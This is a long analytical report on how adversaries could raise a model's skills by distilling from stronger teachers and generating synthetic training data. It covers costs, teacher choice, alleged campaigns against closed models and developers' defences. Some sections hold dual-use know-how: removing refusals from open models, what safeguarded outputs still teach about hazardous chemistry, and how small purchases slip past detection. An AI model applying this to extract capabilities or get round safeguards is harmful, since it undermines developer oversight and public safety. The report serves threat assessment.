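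| Student | Before | Fresh attempts | Fixed attempts | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.0 | 26.2 (45%) | 39.8 (80%) | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3 | 44.9 (61%) | 57.4 (89%) | 62.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 67.1 | 74.1 (96%) | 74.1 (96%) | 74.4 |

(The result for Qwen3-1.7B with fresh attempts comes from an earlier paper.)

Zhao and colleagues think fresh attempts can drift as training goes on, becoming longer and less like anything the teacher would write, which makes the teacher's scores less useful. The problem was worst when the two models started out very different, with few of their most likely next tokens in common. For the Nemotron pair, which started out similar, fresh and fixed attempts worked equally well.

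Some of these gains might not need a stronger model. The two Qwen3 students answered in their direct mode, without long reasoning. Adhinarta and colleagues greatly improved performance in that mode through self-distillation alone, using a second copy of the same model, reasoning at length, as the teacher. A red team would have to try that kind of self-distillation first to find out what a stronger teacher adds.

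The fixed set appeals to an adversary mainly because it requires the teacher only once. Losing access to the teacher afterward wouldn't affect the training.

### Does a better teacher make a better student?

The teacher with the highest score often isn't the best choice. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), eleven teachers each answered 5,000 mathematics problems, and five students trained on each teacher's answers. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests for six of the teachers and two of the students.

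| Teacher | Weights (billions) | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B after training | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 82.5 | 74.6 | 52.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 | 72.7 | 54.1 | 35.2 |

Qwen3-4B-Thinking was about as good a teacher as R1 for the larger student and better for the smaller one, though it has less than a hundredth as many weights. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was a poor teacher for both, despite its high score. All the students but one were Qwen models, which may learn more easily from text written by their own family. But that wouldn't explain all the results, since R1, which belongs to neither family, was nearly the best teacher for the one Llama student.

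Yang and colleagues propose a way to predict which answers will suit a student model. They run the student on an answer and record each token's surprisal, or loss (−log₂ p), and its rank in the student's list of likely tokens. They then divide the average rank by the average surprisal. A lower ratio predicts a better fit. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 1/64, or 6 bits of surprisal. If one ranks second and the other thirtieth, their ratios are 2/6, or 0.33, and 30/6, or 5. The student can learn from both, but it already ranked the first just below its top choice.

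This ratio predicted the students' final scores well, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. An adversary or a red team could use it on a small sample of answers to choose a teacher before paying for a full set.

Other groups have reached conflicting results about which teacher is best. *OpenThoughts* (2025) got better students from QwQ-32B than from R1, by 2.6 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming, although R1 itself outscored QwQ-32B by 8 to 23 points on three harder tests. Of the three teachers tested in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a newer version of R1 produced the best student and QwQ-32B the worst. Both findings could be right, since the best teacher varies from student to student.

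#### Can a teacher be too strong?

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reported that small students could learn more from a Qwen model with 3 billion weights than from one with 72 billion. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that in pre-training, too, a more capable teacher helps up to a point and then makes the student worse. The best teacher can change if the student trains for longer.

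Kajitsuka and colleagues reran the experiments with small reasoning models and also reported the students' scores before distillation, which the original comparison had left out. In most cases the students had been better at mathematics before they trained on either teacher's answers, so the original comparison had mostly measured which teacher's answers lowered their scores less. Qwen's developer had already trained these students extensively in mathematics, and more fine-tuning may have disrupted what they had learned.

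They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were more than 30 points ahead of the students. Distillation usually helped on these tasks. The weaker teacher sometimes produced better small students, but when one teacher was much better than the other, its students were at least as good. The advantage seemed to come mainly from quantity, because a stronger teacher gets more questions right and so more of its answers pass the filter.

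A red team should measure the target model both before and after distillation, because training on a teacher's answers can lower the score of a model that already does well. Somebody who looked only at the final score might conclude that the model can't do the task.

A teacher that scores higher than its student won't necessarily improve it. Li and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion weights that had improved through reinforcement learning and used its earlier version as the teacher. On-policy distillation undid the improvement. They then tried a teacher from the same family with 7 billion weights, which scored slightly higher than the student, and the student got worse in almost exactly the same way. Both teachers had the same habits, and the student learned those habits without matching the larger teacher's score.

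Teachers given additional reinforcement learning produced much larger gains. Li and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation works when the teacher reasons similarly enough to the student and can do something the student hasn't learned.

### Style, reasoning and knowledge

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues objected in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that a student model can learn its teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. For example, a student trained on a teacher's short answers about 1,000 rivers learns, at best, facts about those rivers, but it may also learn to sound just as sure about all the others.

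Reasoning models weakened the objection because their answers include the working. When R1 solves a problem, it writes out its false starts, checks and corrections, and a student model can imitate all of these. Habits like checking a result are a large part of being good at mathematics, so style and ability are much harder to separate there. AIME answers are marked right or wrong regardless of how confident they sound, and DeepSeek's distilled models got far more of them right than the same kind of model trained by reinforcement learning.

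It is less certain whether these students can solve problems they could not solve before. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-weight mathematics model with a version distilled from R1. The distilled version solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts, whereas the version trained by reinforcement learning was not ahead at every number. They attribute the distilled version's gain to new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

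A student model distilled from R1's 800,000 examples solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the original model. Kim and colleagues think it improved because it gained new knowledge. They also trained a 1.5-billion-weight student on QwQ-32B's answers, but only to problems the student had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. It could therefore learn the teacher's way of reasoning but, they argue, little new mathematics. Its accuracy on one attempt rose from 60% to 68%, but with many attempts it solved no more problems than before.

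This doesn't settle the matter. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference is 21 solved against 17. Kim and colleagues' student also trained on at most 30,000 answers, to easier problems. The R1 version may have done better because it practiced more on hard problems, whether or not it learned any new mathematics.

Training on familiar problems also removed some abilities. The original model solved 18 test problems in only one to four of 256 attempts each, and Kim and colleagues' student could no longer solve seven of them. The R1 version lost only two. Like reinforcement learning, teacher data can apparently make a model lose the ability to solve problems it rarely solved before, unless the data includes enough hard material.

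Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) studied hazardous chemistry tasks in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*. They found that training on a stronger model's data closed about 39% of the gap between the best student model and the stronger model, while training on the student's own outputs or on textbooks closed little or none of it.

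The 2023 objection still applies when a skill depends on facts. On-policy distillation is especially limited here because the teacher usually scores only what the student writes. If an answer needs a name that the student would never produce, the teacher can rate one wrong name after another as unlikely without revealing the right one. Answers written by the teacher can supply the name if the teacher can produce it.

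Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about the company's internal documents, which no outside model had seen. Fine-tuning on the documents raised the model's score on those questions from 18% to 43%, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data reduced that loss, with scores of 36% on the document questions and 79% on instruction following. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher for on-policy distillation, which restored most of the lost behaviour and raised the scores to 41% and 83%. The model still had to learn the facts from the documents, because the teacher had never seen them.

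## How freely can an adversary obtain a stronger model's outputs?

An adversary can download an open-weight teacher and run it without asking anyone's permission. To use a closed teacher, the adversary must pay a fee and accept terms of use, and the developer monitors for misuse. A closed teacher also refuses requests on some subjects, and its developer usually hides the reasoning behind its answers.

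### Teachers that anyone can run

With an open-weight teacher, the adversary pays for little besides computing and needs no account that a developer could close. The adversary can read the model's reasoning and its probabilities for every token, which makes every form of distillation possible. If the model refuses a subject, more training can remove the refusals. The practice may not break any rules. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, counts distillation from an open model as authorized if the licence is permissive.

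The largest open models need far more memory than a home computer has. DeepSeek's R1, for example, takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. But a group can rent suitable machines by the hour, or buy answers from a company that hosts open models. It may not need the largest model either, since Yang and colleagues found that a teacher with 4 billion weights did about as well as R1.

The best open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, both in cyber capabilities and more broadly. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, compares models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 scores 163, and Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 158.

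That five-point gap equals roughly four months of progress at the recent pace of the best American models. Their top score was about 142 in January 2025, so they gained about 21 points in the 17 months before Fable 5's launch in June 2026, or 1.2 points a month. The gap has not shrunk steadily. It was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. These earlier figures are read from a chart, and they compare American models with Chinese ones, which is not quite the same as comparing closed models with open ones. An average over general benchmarks could also hide a much wider gap in one hazardous field.

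An adversary whose target model is small can choose from many stronger open models as a teacher. If the target is already the best open model, the adversary needs a closed model to get a teacher that is stronger overall.

### The price of 10,000 answers

Developers of closed models charge by the token. An adversary who wants 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each has to buy 20 million tokens. If the price is P dollars per million output tokens, then

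cost = 20 × P

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 at a list price of $10 per million output tokens. At that price, the 10,000 answers would cost $200. They would cost $20 at $1 per million tokens and $1,000 at $50 per million. The questions add little to the cost because they are usually shorter than the answers and input tokens are cheaper.

Hidden reasoning and discarded answers can both raise the bill. Developers generally charge for hidden reasoning as if it were output. If the model reasons for 8,000 tokens before each 2,000-token answer, an adversary collecting 10,000 answers pays for 100 million tokens, or $1,000 at GPT-5's launch price, but receives only a fifth of them. If a checker then accepts one answer in four, 10,000 accepted answers take 40,000 attempts and cost $4,000. An expert who spent two hours on each of those 10,000 answers would need about ten working years.

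The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling, by about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, or from $3,000 to $4 for 10,000 questions. That 750-fold fall is unusually steep, since a rate of 13-fold a year would give a fall of about 47-fold over 18 months. An adversary who always wants the newest teacher will save less, because the newest models are rarely cheap.

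The buyer also has to accept the developer's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*, OpenAI's terms in early 2025 barred users from training their own models on its outputs, though the company let business customers distil its models on its own platform. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that breaking such terms is a contractual violation. Somebody planning a cyberattack is unlikely to worry about that, so the terms matter mostly because they let the developer close the attacker's account.

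### Refusals and hidden reasoning

Even an adversary who can pay for a teacher's outputs can't get answers that the teacher refuses to give. A developer can train a model to refuse hazardous questions and add filters to block whatever the training misses. The adversary can still get answers to related questions that look harmless, and those answers can be useful. In the hazardous chemistry study by Kaunismaa and colleagues, outputs from a teacher with its safeguards in place still improved the student.

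Hidden reasoning limits what an adversary can obtain even when the model is allowed to answer questions on the subject. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes protected reasoning as the model's internal record for working through a task. A finished solution leaves out the false starts and checks that models trained on R1's reasoning could imitate. But anyone can read R1's reasoning, so a closed developer that hides its model's reasoning protects only what open models can't match. Hiding it also does little to protect a skill that depends on facts, because the answer usually contains them.

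### What developers and governments allege

The best-documented attempts to train on closed models without permission are those that American developers say they caught. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic traced them through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says that one of the three, MiniMax, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

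Anthropic then made larger claims. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's June accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba. A news story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd gives Anthropic's later figures for Alibaba and says Anthropic had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs.

On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning. It said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all the activity was related. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot.

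| Accuser | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Anthropic | Alibaba affiliates | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
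| Anthropic | Alibaba affiliates | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| OpenAI | Partly people linked to Moonshot | 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 prompts | 4,000 |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap in time, so adding them together could count some activity twice. All of these numbers come from the companies making the accusations, and SCSP labels the ones it collected as allegations without independent verification.

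The US government has adopted the accusations and gone further. According to CNAS (2026), another American think tank, a White House memorandum of 23 April described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. It calls distillation the core of these companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement".

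Some of the advisory's details are unreliable. It says that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain some of this discrepancy. The advisory also includes gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI gives away that model's weights under a permissive licence. The campaigns may well have happened as described, but the advisory doesn't reliably show which teacher contributed to which student.

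### How the accused responded

China's government rejects the accusations. A commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to state news agency Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment on the advisory.

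Earlier, in July, the White House official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of drawing on Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied publicly that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record, as 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports. Anthropic had first launched Fable on 9 June, so Moonshot had about five weeks. That is probably too short to build the whole model but long enough to fine-tune one, which is the stage where a teacher model's answers would be most useful. Independent researchers also complained that the US had shown no evidence about K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

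The complaint in this dispute is about deception and competition, not distillation itself. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and the agencies' advisory accepts that too. Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the senators that large developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, as Google does with its Gemini Flash series. Academics also distil companies' models for research, which people largely see as legitimate if the result won't compete commercially.

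Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but she disagrees with the agencies' later view of how much it matters. She considers distillation unlikely to be the main reason those companies keep up, and says that several other factors are at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese engineers. Her position is easier to defend on public evidence, because the number of exchanges shows how hard somebody tried to collect data but not how much the data improved their model. Measuring that improvement would require a comparison with the same model trained without the data.

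### Defences

Developers check who is opening accounts. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI has improved its controls on sign-ups.

They also look for suspicious patterns of use, such as huge numbers of similar requests aimed at one narrow ability, and share what they find with other companies. But the Frontier Model Forum explains that every known method of distillation also has harmless uses. A teacher who wants worked solutions to 500 algebra problems sends much the same requests as somebody building a training set. Toner warns that many of the available measures would flag legitimate customers.

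Some defences make the outputs less useful instead of blocking them. The most common is to withhold the model's reasoning. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and Anthropic says it is developing safeguards with a similar purpose. An honest customer who is wrongly suspected gets worse answers without knowing it.

There is very little evidence about how well defences against distillation work. Anthropic's February announcement lists its defences but gives no figure for how much they reduce distillation. The distillation counts it published later in the year were much higher, which could mean that the defences failed to deter anyone or that Anthropic got better at detecting distillation. OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign against its models on 28 July, four weeks after the earliest activity, and fixed the flaw behind it. By then there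 were 15,000 suspicious users. Closing an account also can't recover the answers its owner has already saved.

### What the campaigns show about a small group

The accused companies are well funded, employ many engineers and want models that are good at nearly everything. An adversary who wants one skill needs far less data. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to improve a model's mathematics. The 10,000 answers priced above are less than a fifteenth of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, whose campaign was the smallest of the three Anthropic described in February. At Alibaba's reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, collecting 10,000 would have taken about five minutes.

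The thousands of fraudulent accounts may also make access look harder than it is. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so companies there couldn't simply sign up, but a small group in a country where Claude is sold could open an ordinary account and pay the list price. Developers find campaigns largely by their volume and coordination, and a small purchase has much less of both.

None of this shows that the group could obtain answers about weapons. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February targeted programming, tool use and general reasoning, which Claude is supposed to help with. Somebody who asks for hazardous information may attract attention with the first question, and 16 million exchanges about harmless subjects don't show how often Claude would answer it. OpenAI's case is closer because the operators obtained something the company meant to withhold, but it was reasoning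 rather than answers on a forbidden subject.

Companies also have computing power and people who know what to ask and how to check the answers. The Frontier Model Forum says that a distilled model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its makers can get and how much computing power they have for training. Fine-tuning is cheap enough that computing power may not hold a small group back. Choosing the questions and recognising bad answers could be harder, particularly if nobody in the group is an expert in the field.

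But a small group may not need its own campaign. If the allegations about Kimi K3 are right, Moonshot has already put some of a closed model's abilities into weights that anyone can download. Anthropic warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. An adversary could then use K3 as the teacher without going through Anthropic, although K3 can only pass on abilities that Moonshot extracted or developed itself.

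## Which skills still need human experts?

Whether an adversary needs human experts depends mostly on whether a teacher model within its reach already has their knowledge, and on how cheaply someone can build a checker that recognises correct answers. The table gives a harmless example of each combination.

| Skill | Does a model hold the knowledge? | Is a right answer cheap to recognise? | What generated data can do | What people still supply |
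|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a program that has unit tests | Yes | Yes | Provide nearly all the worked answers | Tasks and tests |
| Writing a wedding speech | Yes | No | Provide many drafts of uncertain quality | Judgement about which drafts are good |
| Knowing one factory's unpublished holiday calendar | No | Yes, with an answer key | Restate the calendar in many ways | The calendar |
| Performing a laboratory technique that its inventors never wrote down | No | No | Very little | Demonstrations and experiments |

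Programs with tests are the easiest case, because the model can write the answers and a computer can check them.

A model has probably read thousands of wedding speeches and can write a hundred more in minutes, but no test picks out the good ones. Another model could grade them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, note that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, so a model's judgement is somewhat useful. But training rewards whatever the grader likes, and Greenblatt and colleagues' model eventually wrote worse code when another model scored it. Grading is cheaper and more consistent with a rubric, a list of specific criteria such as whether the speech tells a story about the couple. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of, so somebody with good taste has to write it and read a sample of the results.

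An answer key for checking guesses about the factory's calendar already contains the calendar, so anyone who has the key can train the model on it directly. Guessing is useful only when someone can check guesses without already having the answer. A person can open a three-digit bicycle lock without an expert's help by trying codes, in about 500 tries on average, but a ten-digit lock would take about five billion.

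Most real projects need several kinds of skill. Someone launching a weather balloon has to process the readings with a program, follow the local airfield's rules, and fill the balloon without tearing it. A model could have an excellent average score across these tasks and still be no help with filling the balloon.

### Can a model recognise a fact it can't state?

A model can also partly know a fact. Plenty of people who can't name the capital of Australia would pick Canberra from a list. If models are like this, they might be able to guess at facts they barely know and keep the right guesses.

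Davidson and colleagues tested this with 150 invented facts, such as which made-up medicine cures a made-up disease. They wrote ten sentences expressing each fact and fine-tuned eight open models on them. As training went on, they checked whether each model could state the answer, accept the right answer when given it, and reject a wrong one.

With too little training, the models could neither recognise nor state the facts. With more, they consistently learned to recognise them before they could state them. This gap usually closed with further training, although it never quite did in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a red team couldn't tell from the loss alone which stage a model had reached.

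Recognition also lasted longer than recall when Davidson and colleagues went on to train the models on unrelated facts. The ability to state the original facts collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined gradually and then levelled off. When the researchers instead trained the models on a changed answer to a fact, the models stated only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new. A model that checks its own training data may therefore approve outdated answers.

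The same pattern appeared in large commercial models. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of the correct scores that the researchers showed it and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If it kept only the answers it accepted, the share of correct ones would rise to

(0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.12) = 87%

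This is probably optimistic, because a model finds its own mistakes plausible and may be worse at rejecting them than wrong scores made up by someone else. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers to trivia questions and found almost no benefit. Both results could be right, since selection helps only with facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise but not often enough to state reliably.

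When a model barely knows a subject, even a good ability to recognize right answers may be useless. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, so identifying the right one takes about 10 bits of information. A model that has retained only 3 bits might accept the right answer every time and reject seven out of eight wrong ones. It would score about 94% on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong statements. But if it guessed at random among the 1,000 answers and kept only the guesses it accepted, about one in 126 of the kept guesses would be right.

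More reasoning doesn't supply the missing facts either. Davidson and colleagues found that it made no meaningful difference to how often the commercial models stated facts correctly or to their overall accuracy at checking them. Smaller models in the same families rarely answered correctly where the larger ones failed, so a small teacher model that excels at mathematics may still be a poor source of facts.

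### When a model never learned the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered dual-use biology out of the training data, leaving models with hardly any knowledge of it. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents to catch nearly everything on the subject. The resulting models were substantially resistant to later fine-tuning on scientific text about it.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of the subject, but it didn't change what the filtered models knew. This is further evidence that such safeguards only hide what a model knows.

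O'Brien and colleagues did not report training the filtered models on the models' own outputs. Those outputs would presumably contain far less about the subject than scientific papers do, and the models learned slowly even from the papers. Self-generated data might improve how such a model reasons or organises an answer, but it is unlikely to supply the knowledge the model lacks.

A rising test score wouldn't prove that a model had learned the subject. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model rewrite the biology documents to make them false, expecting that training on them would make the filtered models even more ignorant. Instead, the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the multiple-choice questions. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer would score 46%,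 compared with 25% for random guessing. A red team that trains a model on its own text about an unfamiliar subject could see the same kind of improvement without the model learning any facts.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a Claude model, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Removing the subject from the training data had taken away their knowledge of the facts but not their ability to use facts they were given, so assessors also have to consider which documents the adversary has.

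### Turning a few documents into many

Putting documents in the prompt is often the simplest way to give a model facts it lacks. Training the model on them is harder. According to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), a model has to see a fact expressed in hundreds or thousands of different ways to learn it, but a specialised document may mention it only once.

Their solution is to have a model write the other versions:

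1. A model reads a document and lists the people, places and ideas in it.
2. It takes two or three items from the list and writes a passage about how they are related in the document.
3. It repeats this for many other combinations.
4. The model that needs the knowledge trains on all the passages.

A list of 20 items contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so one document can produce over 1,300 different passages.

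Yang, Band and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens, about 350 times as much text. They trained Llama 3 8B on the result, then asked it 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the originals.

| What Llama 3 8B had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training and no documents | 39.5% |
| Training on the original text | Below 39.5% |
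| Training on the generated passages | 56.2% |
| Relevant extracts in the prompt, without training | 60.4% |
| Both the training and the extracts | 62.6% |

The training provided about 80% of the benefit of having the extracts in the prompt. Training on the original text was worse than no training, perhaps because repeating such a narrow set of documents damaged the model's general abilities. Simple paraphrases of the documents worked much worse than the passages about combinations.

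Generating 455 million tokens with a model costs $455 at $1 per million, plus the cost of having the model reread the source for each passage. No person could write that much for close to that price, but the model still needed existing books as its source.

#### What rewriting can't add

Suppose one page of the factory's handbook says that the paint shop closes whenever engineers service the boiler, and another says that they service it on the first Monday in March. A model can combine these and write that the paint shop closes on the first Monday in March. But it cannot work out when the canteen closes by rewriting pages that don't mention the canteen.

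Yang, Band and colleagues express this mathematically by treating knowledge as a set of relations between pairs of items. In simplified form, the share of relations a model knows after training on t passages is

p + C × (1 − (1 − a)^t)

Here p is the share that the documents state directly, C is the additional share that follows from combining those statements, and a is the chance that one passage covers a particular missing relation. (This a is not a pass rate, and the full formula lets it vary between relations.)

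If the documents state 10% of the relations, another 30% follow from them, and a is 0.001, the model will have learned 29% of the relations after 1,000 passages and nearly 40% after 5,000. It can never learn more than 40%. The researchers say the method "rearranges" knowledge that the sources contain.

The passages can come from a model about as capable as the one being trained. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, repeated the experiment with such a model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as the writer. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's passages, but adding text raised it at the same rate, and it was still rising at 334 million tokens. The target model may therefore be able to do most of the writing itself, as long as somebody gives it the documents.

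A model that writes training data will make some mistakes. Researchers on the project examined 150 sentences from GPT-4's passages. About half were interpretation or opinion, and the source supported 94% of the rest. A 6% error rate may not matter in questions about short stories, but one wrong quantity in a set of instructions could ruin the result.

The method also helped with technical material, though less. Yang used transcripts of 15 university-level lectures on subjects such as data science, and accuracy on exam questions rose from 48.3% to 53.9%. The improvement may have been smaller because the concepts were harder than those in the stories, or because there was much less source text and much less training.

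#### How far the documents stretch

Later work has made the method more effective. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), models generated their own strategies for studying the source material. A model with 8 billion weights scored 66% on factual questions based on Wikipedia, about four times its score after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions about companies' financial documents, it scored only 26%, up from about 10%.

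More rewriting doesn't always help. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing methods on the same collection of stories. Each improved accuracy at first, then levelled off below the score the model got when it had extracts in its prompt, even when a much larger model did the writing. A mixture of generated documents and generated questions with explained answers did better. After training on 700 million tokens of this mixture, Llama 3.1 8B answered 67.0% of the questions correctly without the documents, compared with about 65% when it had extracts but not this training.

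Questions and documents seem to teach a model different things. Adding questions about medical records, written for another test, also made training on the story documents more effective, even though those questions contained no facts about the stories. Han and colleagues think the questions mostly teach a model how to recall what it has learned, while the documents provide most of the facts. An adversary could reuse questions from an ordinary subject to teach recall, but would still need documents on the specialised subject.

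Larger models need less rewritten text. Han and colleagues estimate that a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights needs about 102 times as many generated tokens as original ones to match the score it gets with extracts, while one with 1.7 billion needs 813 times as many. A training set of 100 million tokens might therefore contain the contents of a million tokens of expert text, or a tenth of that, depending on the size of the model. *SPA* (2026) describes a way to expand documents without any questions or labels from the subject, but somebody still has to provide the documents.

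### From writing answers to writing tests

Developers pay many experts to help train ordinary models, and that market shows which parts of the work developers can't yet automate. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI. They report that companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mostly human-labelled examples, now also sell tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task comes with a grader, such as a set of unit tests or a model that applies a rubric.

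According to Fortune (2026), Mercor's contractors use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at small tasks, such as writing a financial memo or a legal brief. The company says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and pays about $2 million a day, at an average of $86 an hour. If both pay figures are right, contractors work a total of about 23,000 hours a day.

Specialists can earn much more for training AI models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. It also reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for this kind of work.

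Such offers vary too widely to give a single price for expertise. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the typical hourly rates that platforms advertised in November and early December 2026. Rates for law, medicine and finance work open to people in the US ranged from $24 to $300. These are advertised rates, not actual earnings, and they don't separate pay for writing answers from pay for writing tests. The interviews and job descriptions are therefore better evidence of the change than the pay is.

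Tasks with graders are expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 each, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. At Mercor's average rate, an expert who spends two hours on a worked answer costs $172, which is slightly less than even the cheapest tasks in that range. The advantage of a task is that a model can attempt it many times. If a task costs K dollars and the trainer wants n accepted answers to it, then

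cost per accepted answer = K/n + c/a

where c is again the cost of one attempt and a the pass rate. Suppose a task costs $1,000, an attempt costs 2 cents and a quarter of attempts pass. With 16 accepted answers, each costs $62.50 for the expert's work and 8 cents for computing. (Sixteen answers to one task usually teach a model less than answers to 16 different tasks, so the saving is smaller than it looks.)

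Experts spend much of their time preventing mistakes in the grader. Interviewees said the most important quality of a task was that a model couldn't get a high score without solving it, and that achieving this took many rounds of testing. The task also has to be the right difficulty, and several interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2 to 3% of attempts. When a model never succeeds, a second expert may have to solve the task without seeing the answer to show that it is possible.

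One founder of a company that makes tasks said that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them. Another interviewee worried that contractors might be using language models to do the work, so a developer could pay an expert's rate for another model's data. Barber and Denain also heard that subject knowledge matters more than machine learning skill for writing good tasks. Capable programmers might therefore struggle to write reliable tests for a field without an expert in it.

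Experts still write and demonstrate answers. One interviewee said demand for imitation training was growing in tasks that combine reasoning with tool use. Imitation training suits work where good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. Laboratory work may need demonstrations for a different reason.

### Skills no model has yet, and skills that need an experiment

A teacher model may have a skill next year that no model has today. Suppose no model can write a certain mathematical proof, but a computer can check one in seconds. Once one model writes the proof, it can be used to help train others, and until then an adversary can keep trying on easier problems. Any assessment that a skill still needs experts should specify which models were considered and when.

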